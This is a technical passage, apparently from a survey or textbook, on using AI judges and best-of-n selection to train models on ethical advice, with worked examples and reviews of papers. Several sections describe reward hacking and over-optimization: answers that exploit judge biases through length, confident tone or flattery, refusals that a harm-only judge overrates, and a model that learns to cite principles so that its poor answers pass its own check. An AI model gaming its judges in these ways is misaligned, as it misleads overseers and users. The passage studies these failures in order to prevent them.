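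The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every model tested, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, even though checking a finished grid is much easier in principle than filling one in. Smaller models apparently couldn't do even the check. Qwen-2 72B, one of the models that gained, solved 9% of the puzzles, and selection raised this by 17 points.

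When models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10, so the scores gave little basis for choosing between answers. Requiring an answer to pass several differently worded checks usually worked better than using any one check. For Qwen-2 72B on school mathematics, three checks each gained 2.1 to 2.5 points when used alone, and together they gained 3.65. The gap shrank to almost nothing after two or three rounds of training.

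Models have improved a lot since then, so the size at which self-judging starts to work is out of date, but the difference between tasks probably still holds. A generator that judges its own advice to the clinic worker can be useful for checking whether the advice warns about retaliation, which resembles checking a grid. It can be nearly useless for checking whether the law obliges clinicians to report, which resembles answering a trivia question.

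### Is judging easier than answering when the question is ethical?

Bell and colleagues conclude in *Reflect* that models are better at noticing violations of written principles than at avoiding them. They base this on a method in which a model drafts an answer under ten or twelve principles, rates its own draft on each, and rewrites the draft if any rating is too low. On one set of prompts, the share of failed principle checks fell from 10.4% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 16.9% to 6.0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

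The evidence is indirect. A second pass gives the model more computation and a draft to build on, and either might improve the answer even if the ratings were poor. Some of the principles are also easy to check, such as one that asks for a historical parallel from outside the West. Chen and colleagues describe research in which unaided self-correction remained somewhat useful for explicit, checkable constraints, which would include this one, but was less useful for open-ended reasoning.

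*Reflect* also contains contrary evidence. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on its revised answers, putting the fine-tuned model through the same process could give worse results than using the original. They suggest that it had learned to mention the principles by name, so poor answers looked compliant and passed its own check. They did not test this explanation, but it points to a risk that training will teach a generator the surface features its judge relies on.

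Self-judging fails in a similar way in mathematics and science, where the failure can be detected with an answer key. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had a model judge and revise its solutions over many rounds. The scores it gave itself rose, but its accuracy did not. The model could often find the errors when it had a correct solution to compare with, so they trained it to imitate the judgments it made with that help. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 1.5% without judging, 2.1% with the untrained judge and 21.0% with the trained one.

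The clinic question has no correct solution to check answers against. The nearest substitute may be a reference sheet, written by people who know the field, that lists the reporting rules, the protections for staff and the considerations a good answer should weigh. The judge could then compare parts of an answer with the sheet, but would still have to decide how well the answer weighs those considerations.

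Models also justify moral verdicts somewhat differently from people. Machidon and colleagues found an overlap of 0.350 between the principles that models and people cited for everyday actions, compared with 0.420 between people. For cases about duties and excuses, the figures were 0.235 and 0.265. The difference is modest, since people overlap so little with one another, but it would affect a judge that grades reasons more than it would affect one that grades verdicts.

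On this evidence, judging an answer seems easier than writing one when someone can name the fault in advance. It is much less clear whether weighing two duties is easier in someone else's answer than in one's own.

### Reflect-Reasoning: one model as generator and judge

The most direct test comes from the same research group. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique and revise their own drafts under principles they had not seen before. They used reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the probability of whole responses according to a reward, rather than best-of-n selection or fine-tuning on the top candidate. The work is relevant here because a judge sets the reward by comparing a model's own outputs on value questions without an answer key.

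In the first phase of training, the model drafts an answer to a prompt, given 8 to 15 principles. GPT-4.1, a larger model, then decides whether the draft needs revision and, if so, writes a critique and a new version. The smaller model learns by supervised fine-tuning to produce the whole sequence itself. In the second phase, it generates groups of these sequences, and a judge compares each draft with the untrained model's answer and each revision with its draft. The first comparison stops the model from writing bad drafts to make its revisions look good. The reward also includes a ranking of the final answers within the group, a format check and a length penalty.

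The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and had Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different family than the training judges, compare their responses with those of untrained models on held-out principles. Counting ties as half, the trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons against untrained models given the principles in a system prompt, and 66.8% to 86.9% against untrained models prompted to critique and revise. Most results also clearly favored the trained models in finance and medicine, which training had not covered, although one model only matched system prompting in finance.

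For the model with the largest gains, Tulu 3 8B, the researchers also replaced the strong training judge with the untrained model itself, and tested a version that stopped after the first phase:

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Win rate against system prompting | Win rate against prompted reflection |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Both phases, untrained base model as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
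| Both phases, strong judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

A model with no special training as a judge thus provided a useful signal about its own successor's answers. The 89.2% also reflects what that version had already learned from GPT-4.1's critiques and revisions, so it does not measure self-improvement. The self-judged version scored 39 points above the 50% expected from an even contest, and 28 of those points were already there after the first phase. Against prompted reflection, the first phase accounts for about half of the margin over 50%.

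The difference between the first row and the second, 11 points in one column and 15 in the other, is the fairer measure of self-judging. Even this difference depends partly on the teacher, because the judge could only reward good critiques that the model was already able to write, and GPT-4.1 had taught it to write them. The paper does not include a run with no larger model at any stage, so it does not show how much the generator can do alone.

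The human validation raises another doubt about the judge, because Claude's agreement with people varied widely with the type of comparison. Bell and colleagues recruited 162 people to make some of the same comparisons as Claude. On the held-out principles, Claude matched the majority of annotators in 78.9% of cases, while a single annotator matched the majority of the others in 70.7%. But Claude matched the majority in 96.6% of cases when the rival answer came from system prompting, and in only 60.7% when it came from prompted reflection. For comparisons with prompted reflection, the rate was 46.7% in finance and 55.6% in medicine.

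Even the 96.6% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people preferred the trained model's answer in all 29 of those comparisons. A judge that always picked that model would have scored 100%. In the 28 closer comparisons, people favoured the trained model 77% of the time and Claude did so 84% of the time. Ignoring ties, two judges choosing independently at those rates would agree in about two-thirds of cases, and the measured agreement was slightly lower. The sample is small and the margin of error is 18 points, so these figures don't show whether Claude had any skill at telling which answers were better.

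The human votes still support the main result, since people also preferred the trained model. But best-of-n depends on judging individual pairs correctly, and a judge can get those wrong even when its average is right. Ten answers sampled from one generator probably resemble the close comparisons more than the easy ones.

The researchers left a fourth domain, law, out of their main results because they could not validate the judge there. Claude matched the human majority in about 59% of cases. Shortening the list of legal principles from 53 to 12 lowered one model's win rate against system prompting from 48.7% to 15.8%. Anyone who has a judge apply a long list of professional duties to a question like the clinic worker's should check whether a shorter list reverses its verdicts.

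### Known biases

Some of a judge's errors are predictable. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several in five publicly available reward models, including the one then leading a standard ranking. They mostly used questions with known answers, so they could vary a response's style without changing whether it was correct.

The best-known bias concerns answer length. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Rubrics can bring back the preference for long answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), criteria that reward an answer for including something carried about 90% of the weight in one rubric-based system, and longer answers met more of them.

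Length is also a concern for Reflect-Reasoning, whose final answers were on average twice as long as those from prompted reflection. When Bell and colleagues looked only at cases where both methods revised and the trained model's answer was the same length or shorter, Tulu still won 75.8% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model won 45.2%, so Olmo's overall advantage may come partly from length or from revising more often.

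All five reward models also favoured a confident tone. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. This is a serious fault in a judge of ethical advice, because it would tend to make the judge pick the blunt answer to the clinic worker over the careful, hedged one.

The bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to remove than those involving length and hedging. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers could reduce the length and hedging biases by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to each and subtracting it. Doing the same for agreement also made the models less likely to side with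 users who were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that successfully correcting one bias may strengthen others. For example, a reward model corrected only for length may rely more on confident tone or flattery.

Judges may also favour a familiar style. Fein and colleagues estimated how typical each response was of ten different language models and compared this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. A generator can therefore score well partly by sounding like a model the judge favours. Using a judge from another model family reduces the risk of direct self-preference, but that judge will have its own stylistic preferences.

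Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the values it inherits from that model are the least visible of these biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which two reward models scored every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

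Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in ten leading reward models across 54 such questions. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The difference narrowed early in training and then levelled off, and mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many comparisons.

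Scores for single words do not prove that the same tilt affects full-length advice. If it does, then on questions like the care-home one, where two good answers favour different values, a developer who picked a reward model for its accuracy could be choosing between those answers without knowing it.

### Testing a judge before using it

A developer can check for all of these problems before training, using responses from the actual candidate pools. The validation of Reflect-Reasoning suggests that a judge's published accuracy on other material is a poor guide to how well it will judge these responses.

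The first step is to have experts label a random sample that includes responses the judge rejected. For the clinic question, the experts might be people who have handled fraud reports in healthcare. At least three experts should label each response independently, without knowing what the judge decided or which model wrote it. If they disagree about whether a response is good advice, the judge's decision on it is better treated as a difference of view than as an error. The labels for the remaining responses give estimates of p, t and f.

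These estimates need many labels. If experts find 200 bad answers and the judge accepted 10 of them, f is about 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. With p = 0.30 and t = 0.90, the good share of the training set could then range from 81% to 93%. Labelling a few hundred accepted responses takes less work and measures that share directly, but it doesn't show how many good answers the judge rejected. The sample should also include pairs of similar answers to the same prompt, since the judge has to choose between such answers in best-of-n.

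Next, the developer should calculate error rates separately for each type of dilemma. In tests by Machidon and colleagues, Gemma 12B matched the human majority on 78.5% of moral questions overall. It reached 91% on questions of everyday right and wrong, but only 50.5% when choosing which of two outcomes was better for people's welfare, about what guessing would achieve. The three leading models had smaller gaps, but they too were weaker on questions of fairness and what people deserve (82% to 88%) than on everyday right and wrong (91% to 94%).

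Developers should test the judge on each type of fault, as well as on each type of dilemma. If the experts write a short reason beside each bad answer, the developer can group the answers by fault and look for a group in which the judge accepts every answer. Even three examples of a fault are useful, because a judge with f = 0.20 for that fault would accept all three less than 1% of the time. If the judge does accept all three, the developer has reason to collect more.

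A judge that compares two responses should be given each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order should count as a tie. Fein and colleagues found that an answer's position shifted their reward models' choices by 2% to 28%, even though these models score text and do not choose from a list. Yes-or-no questions need a similar check with the wording reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates several sources of this bias, including the position of an option and the word "yes" or "no" itself.

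Paraphrases test the rest, and they need few expert labels because the judge's score should stay the same. Some should reword the user's question. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) found that grammatical person and gender affected whether models from six families called a sentence fair. The models were less likely than average to call sentences about men fair, and more likely to call sentences about non-binary people fair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar shifts when the language of the prompt changes. It adds that models' moral preferences can be nearly all-or-nothing where people's are graded, so an extreme score from a judge doesn't show that people would agree.

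Other paraphrases should make the answer longer, shorter, more hedged or more assertive without changing its advice. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set that covers seven such superficial features, including appeals to authority, emotional tone and concreteness. The resulting changes in score should be compared with the usual gap between the best and second-best candidates in a pool. If padding an answer with an extra paragraph changes its score by more than that gap, length is deciding many of the winners.

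A judge that fails on one type of dilemma may still be good enough for the others, and people can handle the type it gets wrong. The test results apply only to the generator that produced the sample. Training changes which mistakes the generator makes, so developers who repeat the cycle need new labels each time. Some also retrain the judge along with the generator.

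## Choosing how many candidates to draw

Drawing more candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a good answer, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a serious mistake. If the judge is perfect, extra candidates never hurt, although each one helps less than the last. With a real judge, the selected answers may stop improving or get worse as the pool grows.

### What a perfect judge gains

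If a share p of the generator's answers to a prompt is good, n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance that the pool holds a good answer = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A perfect judge always finds the desired answer if it is among the candidates. If each draw has probability p of producing that answer, a 95% chance of getting it at least once takes roughly 3/p draws. This comes to 29 draws for the careful answer to the clinic question and 299 for an answer the generator gives one time in a hundred.

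Similar reasoning gives the probability of every response that best-of-n might return. Suppose no two different responses get the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the cases where they all score strictly lower leaves

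probability that best-of-n returns y = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

The three kinds of clinic answer can be treated as three responses, ranked from worst to best as evasive, blunt and careful. Their probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the cumulative probability F is 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-4 nearly eliminates the evasive answer, returning it 0.8% of the time, but it still returns the blunt answer 64.8% of the time and the careful one 34.4%.

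Win rate is the share of comparisons in which the selected response beats a single fresh draw from the generator. Without ties, the n candidates and the fresh draw are each equally likely to be the best, so the selected response wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound, since ties can only lower the win rate. In the clinic example, with a tie counted as half a win, best-of-4 wins 71.7% of the time, and the bound is 80%.

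The bound assumes that whoever compares the responses ranks them exactly as the judge does. In the WebGPT experiment, people preferred the judge's pick from 64 answers 68% of the time, far below the bound of 98.5%. Judge errors and disagreement among people could both contribute to the gap.

### How far selection moves the generator

KL divergence measures how far the distribution of selected responses is from the generator's distribution. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the selected responses. Developers usually want it small, because a model that stays close to the original tends to keep its other abilities.

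For best-of-n, let u be the share of the generator's responses that score below a given one. If each response has a tiny probability, selection multiplies that probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u among the winners, which is −1/n. The result is

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and showed that it can be far too high. In their example, a generator has two equally likely outputs, and the judge prefers one. Best-of-n returns the worse output only when all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

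The formula is close to exact when the scores are distinct and the generator is unlikely to produce the same response twice in one pool. Long advice about a dilemma usually doesn't repeat, but answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?" do, and Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose for such prompts even at about 20 samples.

| n | Pool holds a good answer (p = 10%) | Pool holds a good answer (p = 1%) | Win-rate bound | KL bound |
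|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Going from one candidate to four adds 30 points to the win-rate bound, while going from 16 to 64 adds only about four points for 48 more draws. A developer looking for answers the generator seldom writes still has a reason to draw many candidates. When p is 1%, going from 16 draws to 64 raises the chance of getting at least one good answer from 15% to 47%.

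In rejection sampling, if a share w of the generator's responses reaches the pass mark, finding one takes 1/w draws on average. The KL divergence is ln(1/w), and the win rate is 1 − w/2. If one response in ten reaches the pass mark, the win rate is 95%, with an average of ten draws and a KL divergence of 2.30. Best-of-n needs 19 draws for the same win rate, but its KL divergence is only about 2.00. Rejection sampling therefore reaches a given win rate with fewer draws but a larger KL divergence.

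### A pass-or-fail judge that makes mistakes

The earlier worked example had 30% good candidates and a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The judge accepts 41% of all candidates, and about 66% of those it accepts are good. Suppose best-of-n picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all of them if the judge rejects every one. The judge rejects all n with probability 0.59^n, and only about 5% of rejected answers are good, so

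good share = 0.66 · (1 − 0.59^n) + 0.05 · 0.59^n

With four candidates this comes to about 58%, compared with 76% for a perfect judge. The last column of the table gives the figures for a judge that accepts only 5% of bad answers.

| n | Perfect judge | Accepts 20% of bad answers | Accepts 5% of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 88% |
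| 64 | 100% | 66% | 89% |

After about 16 draws, nearly every pool contains an accepted candidate, and further draws only add accepted candidates that the judge cannot tell apart. The better judge picks better answers from four candidates than the worse judge does from any number.

### Why more candidates can make the result worse

Numerical scores let the judge rank answers that would all have passed a pass/fail check. This helps if the best answers score highest. If some bad answers score higher than the best ones, a larger pool is more likely to contain one, and best-of-n will pick it.

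Suppose 30% of candidates are good and score 7 out of 10, and 69% are bad and score 4. The remaining 1% are bad but score 9, perhaps because they are fluent and confident and leave out the risk of retaliation. Best-of-n returns a good answer when the pool has at least one good candidate and no overrated one. The probability of this is 0.99^n − 0.69^n.

| n | Good answers selected | Average score of the selected answer |
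|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 73% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 7.1 |
| 64 | 53% | 7.9 |
| 256 | 8% | 8.8 |

The score keeps rising down the table, but the share of good answers peaks at n = 10 and then falls sharply. The judge would still look excellent in a test on random pairs of one good and one bad answer, because it prefers the good one 98.6% of the time.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the general case as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. When n is small, average scores mostly decide the contest. When n is large, the spread of the scores matters more, because a group with more variable scores produces more extreme ones. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, correct responses score higher on average and incorrect ones vary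 more, then accuracy first rises and later falls. The incorrect responses catch up at roughly

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in spreads)²)]

where spread means standard deviation. With averages one point apart and spreads of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger spread is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Such sensitivity makes the formula hard to use for planning, because a small error in estimating the spreads changes the answer several hundredfold.

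The pattern it describes seems to be common. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems with leading open reward models. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. The study covers only problems with checkable answers, though the mechanism doesn't require them.

### The curve fitted in 2022

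*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, used the smaller models to select answers, and tracked the gold score as selection became more intense.

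They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, and found that for best-of-n the gain in gold score followed

R = d · (α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. After fitting the curve on data up to n = 1,000, they tested its prediction up to n = 60,000, and it held. Larger reward models gave better results, and so did more training data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly learned anything. Using a larger generator barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

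The shape of the curve favours small pools. If the gain peaks at n = 64, the formula implies that n = 4 gives about 70% of the maximum and n = 16 gives 94%. Even n = 1,024 gives 87%. In this setting, a developer who draws too few candidates loses little, and one who draws too many mainly wastes computation. The gain falls much faster in the example with overrated answers because all its errors are at the very top of the scale.

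Gao and colleagues also distinguished scoring errors that only reduce the benefit of selection from those that make the selected answers worse. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection still improves average quality, but by less than it raises the score. When the noise varies as much as quality does, quality rises half as much as the score. Such noise cannot explain a decline in quality, which they attributed mainly to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of its training examples, then apply the rule to answers so long that it no longer holds.

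The gold standard was a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. That gap could be the larger problem on an ethical question.

### Coverage, judge error and regret

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how well selection can work when the judge is imperfect. They compare the selected responses with those of a target model that gives better answers. The regret is the average true quality of the target's responses minus that of the selected responses. Two quantities limit how small the regret can be.

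The coverage coefficient, C, measures how rare the target's responses are under the generator:

C = average, over the target's responses, of (target's probability ÷ generator's probability)

The generator gives a careful answer to the clinic question 10% of the time. If the target always gives one, and chooses among careful answers in the same proportions as the generator, each careful answer is ten times as likely under the target, so C is 10. If the generator gave careful answers 1% of the time, C would be 100.

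Judge error, ε², is the average squared difference between the judge's score and true quality over the generator's responses. It can be small even when the judge is very wrong about a small group of responses. If the judge overrates 1% of responses by half the scale and scores the rest correctly, ε² is only 0.0025 and ε is 0.05.

Huang and colleagues proved that for any selection method, and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there are cases in which

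regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is 0.25. Drawing more candidates cannot remove this loss, because the judge's scores lack the information needed to avoid it. The square root of C appears because good responses may make up only a fraction 1/C of the generator's output, and the judge's errors may be concentrated on those responses.

The earlier example with overrated answers shows the same interaction. When good answers are rare, it takes a larger pool to find one, but a larger pool is also more likely to include an overrated answer. When 30% of candidates were good, best-of-10 returned a good answer 88% of the time. If only 1% are good and another 1% are overrated, the best choice is n = 69, and even then only 25% of the selected answers are good.

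For best-of-n in particular, Huang and colleagues found that regret is at most a constant times

C · L / n + √n · ε

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term shrinks as the pool becomes more likely to contain something as good as the target's answer. The second grows as selection reaches responses that the judge rates badly wrong. The best n balances the two terms, but the resulting guarantee improves only with ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method improves with ε. Cutting ε to an eighth would cut the best-of-n guarantee to about a quarter. The researchers also constructed cases where best-of-n really does this badly for every n, so the weakness is not just a loose proof.

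They blame the fact that n sets both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the judge. Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates these. It draws a pool of responses, computes a cut-off score, and gives each response above the cut-off a weight proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds it. Responses below the cut-off get no weight. The method then accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to their weights and returns the first one accepted. A separate setting controls how cautious the weights are, and for a fixed setting the guarantee does not worsen as the pool grows.

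In the example with overrated answers, a cut-off of 5 gives an answer that scores 9 twice the weight of one that scores 7. About 94% of the selected answers are then good, no matter how many candidates the developer draws.

In experiments with pools of 8,192 responses, the benefit of the pessimistic method depended on the reward model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n on school mathematics ended 5.6% below the generator's own accuracy, while the pessimistic method ended 0.9% above it. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Pessimism therefore seems to be more useful as protection against a poor reward model than as a general improvement.

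### Average quality or win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about plain best-of-n than the 2025 paper, which Block co-wrote. They measured success by win rate against the generator, and the judge's error by how often it misorders two of the generator's responses. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee much better results.

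Both results can hold because one concerns average quality and the other concerns win rate. The hard cases for average quality involve a small group of responses whose true quality differs greatly from the rest. Misjudging them lowers average quality a lot, but in a win rate each comparison counts as one win or one loss, whatever the margin. The pessimistic method can do much worse than necessary on win rate.

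When every answer is either right or wrong, average quality and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Both also find that too large an n does harm.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural measure, because people can say which of two answers they prefer but have no agreed scale for how good each one is. This describes the care-home question fairly well. But suppose a method improves 99 answers by one point each and makes the hundredth dangerous, lowering its score by 200 points. The method has a win rate of 99% but leaves users worse off overall. A developer who reports win rates on sensitive questions should therefore separately count the selected answers that are seriously harmful.

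### What over-optimized advice looks like

When selection is over-optimized, the winning answers tend to have whatever traits the judge overrates. In their other experiments, Gao and colleagues found that optimized models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. On the clinic question, the extra length would probably consist of caveats. The answer might warn about retaliation, defamation, privacy, stress and the limits of AI advice without saying what to do first.

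The biases of particular judges should produce other symptoms, though these are predictions, not measurements. A rubric that rewards naming ethical principles could favour moralizing, such as a paragraph on honesty for someone who is already trying to report a fraud. Reward models that score agreement with users' mistaken suggestions highly would favour flattery. They might give a higher score to an answer that praises the user's courage and accepts the accusation without asking about coding errors.

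Blanket refusal is a risk when the judge checks only for harm, since refusals rarely contain harmful content. Suppose the generator refuses a harmless question 2% of the time and the judge gives refusals its highest score. With the same generator, best-of-4 returns a refusal about 8% of the time, best-of-16 about 28%, and best-of-64 about 73%. Developers can easily watch for this by plotting the winners' length, refusal rate and number of caveats against n.

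*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest direct experiment, which used prompts designed to expose safety weaknesses. The researchers sampled responses from a small Olmo model, selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and had a separate language model judge the results. With the weak reward model, quality declined when n was large. This is evidence that over-optimization can affect sensitive prompts, but the study used one small generator and measured overall quality without describing how the answers went wrong.

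### A procedure for choosing n

A developer can find a suitable n before building the full training set.

1. Set aside about 200 prompts that represent the dilemmas of interest, and draw 64 candidates for each.
2. Score every candidate with the judge that will do the selecting.
3. Find the winners for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 by taking random subsets of each pool.
4. Have people, or a second judge, rate those winners without knowing which n produced them.
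5. Plot both sets of ratings against n, and choose the smallest n beyond which the independent ratings stop improving.

One pool is enough for all the smaller values of n. If a pool has N candidates with different scores, the one ranked k-th wins in a random subset of size n with probability

C(N − k, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) here is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top candidate out of 64 therefore wins a quarter of all subsets of 16. Averaging the ratings with these probabilities gives a steadier estimate than a single random subset, if the developer can afford to have a second judge rate the whole pool. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this type, which came from the WebGPT project.

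If the selecting judge's score keeps rising as n grows while the independent ratings level off or fall, selection has started to favor answers that the judge scores too highly. A second judge with the same errors will not reveal this, so people should rate at least some of the winners at the largest n, where shared errors would be easiest to see.

With 200 prompts, a measured share of 60% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the plot is too imprecise to show whether n = 16 is two points better than n = 8. Since small pools take less compute and are safer, the developer should choose the smaller n unless the evidence for the larger one is clear. Huang and colleagues note that the n at which harm begins may be impossible to know for an individual prompt, but the developer can still choose a separate n for each type of dilemma.

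Yano and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores as they come in and treats the curve with the higher average as the correct answers. It stops sampling at the estimated n*, but never before 32 candidates. On mathematics and programming problems where best-of-n was declining, this improved accuracy and saved computation. For ethical advice, the two curves might as easily separate long answers from short ones, or one side of the care-home question from the other, so independent ratings are safer.

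### Limiting the damage from judge errors

The simplest remedy is to cap n. Best-of-n can return only a response it has drawn, so it can make any response at most n times as likely. With n = 16, a fault that affects one candidate in a thousand can affect at most 1.6% of selected answers. The cap also limits how common good answers can become, which is a serious drawback when they are rare.

Sriraman and Block suggest a way to draw a large pool without relying on the top score. The developer chooses a number M, ranks the N candidates, and picks at random from the best N/M of them. No response becomes much more than M times as likely as it was before selection, and this limit still holds as N grows. In the example with overrated answers, picking from the top quarter of a large pool gives 96% good answers, compared with 88% for best-of-10. But M still needs tuning. Only one clinic answer in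 ten is careful, so even if a perfect judge ranked the pool, picking from the top quarter would return a careful answer just 40% of the time.

Soft best-of-n, the method that Aminian and colleagues studied, also picks at random but favours higher scores. If the candidates score s₁ to s_n, then

probability of choosing candidate i = exp(b·s_i) / Σ exp(b·s_j)

Setting b to zero gives a random candidate, and a very large b gives ordinary best-of-n. In their experiment, softer selection reduced the decline caused by the weak reward model. In their analysis, ordinary best-of-n works better when the judge is accurate, because softening then only discards useful information.

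Soft selection only partly solves the problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots and found only a modest benefit, and no single value of b worked best for both safety and task success. Part of the difficulty is that the exponential gives a large advantage to extreme scores. In the example with overrated answers, no value of b yields more than about 74% good answers from a very large pool. These methods would rank differently with other patterns of scores, so a developer should compare them on the same labelled prompts used to choose n.

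A judge ensemble addresses the errors more directly. Several judges score each candidate, and the developer uses their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest. Suppose a second judge overrates only one in a hundred of the bad answers that the first overrates. Taking the lower score cuts the overrated share of candidates from 1% to 0.01%, which raises the chance that best-of-64 returns a good answer from 53% to more than 99%. As with pass-or-fail judges, the benefit depends on the judges making different mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles reduced but did not eliminate this kind of failure, and adds that running several reward models can be too expensive.

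## Training the model on the selected responses

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as moving the computation for a search into training, instead of repeating it for every input. How much of the search's benefit the model keeps depends on what the training loss rewards.

### What the loss rewards

Fine-tuning minimises

loss = − average of log p(y | x) over the selected pairs of prompt x and response y

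The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so training raises the probability of each token given the ones before it.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show where this leads when the responses come from best-of-n. The KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the model is

KL = average over best-of-n responses of [log p_best(y | x) − log p(y | x)]

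The old generator and the judge determine the first term, so training cannot change it. The second term is the fine-tuning loss, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence. The divergence reaches zero only when the model gives every response the same probability as best-of-n does. A perfectly fitted model therefore only matches best-of-n from the old generator.

On the clinic question, best-of-4 with a perfect judge returns a careful answer 34.4% of the time. If each kind of answer counts as a single response, three models would have these losses on the selected answers:

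| Model | Evasive | Blunt | Careful | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.13 |
| Exact match with best-of-4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% | 0.69 |
| Mostly careful model | 1% | 9% | 90% | 1.63 |

The mostly careful model gives much better advice than the other two, but it has the highest loss because almost two-thirds of the training examples are blunt. Most pools of four contain no careful answer, so best-of-4 keeps a blunt one. If the developer discards those pools, all the remaining training examples are careful, and a model that is always careful has the lowest loss. The quality of the answers the developer keeps limits what one round of training can achieve.

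Trained models usually fall short of that limit. The developer typically keeps one response per prompt, which is a single draw from the distribution the model is meant to learn. The model must learn what good answers have in common from thousands of these draws, and training repeatedly on a small set may teach it their wording instead. Lambert warns that reusing every prompt from the model's earlier instruction training can cause overfitting.

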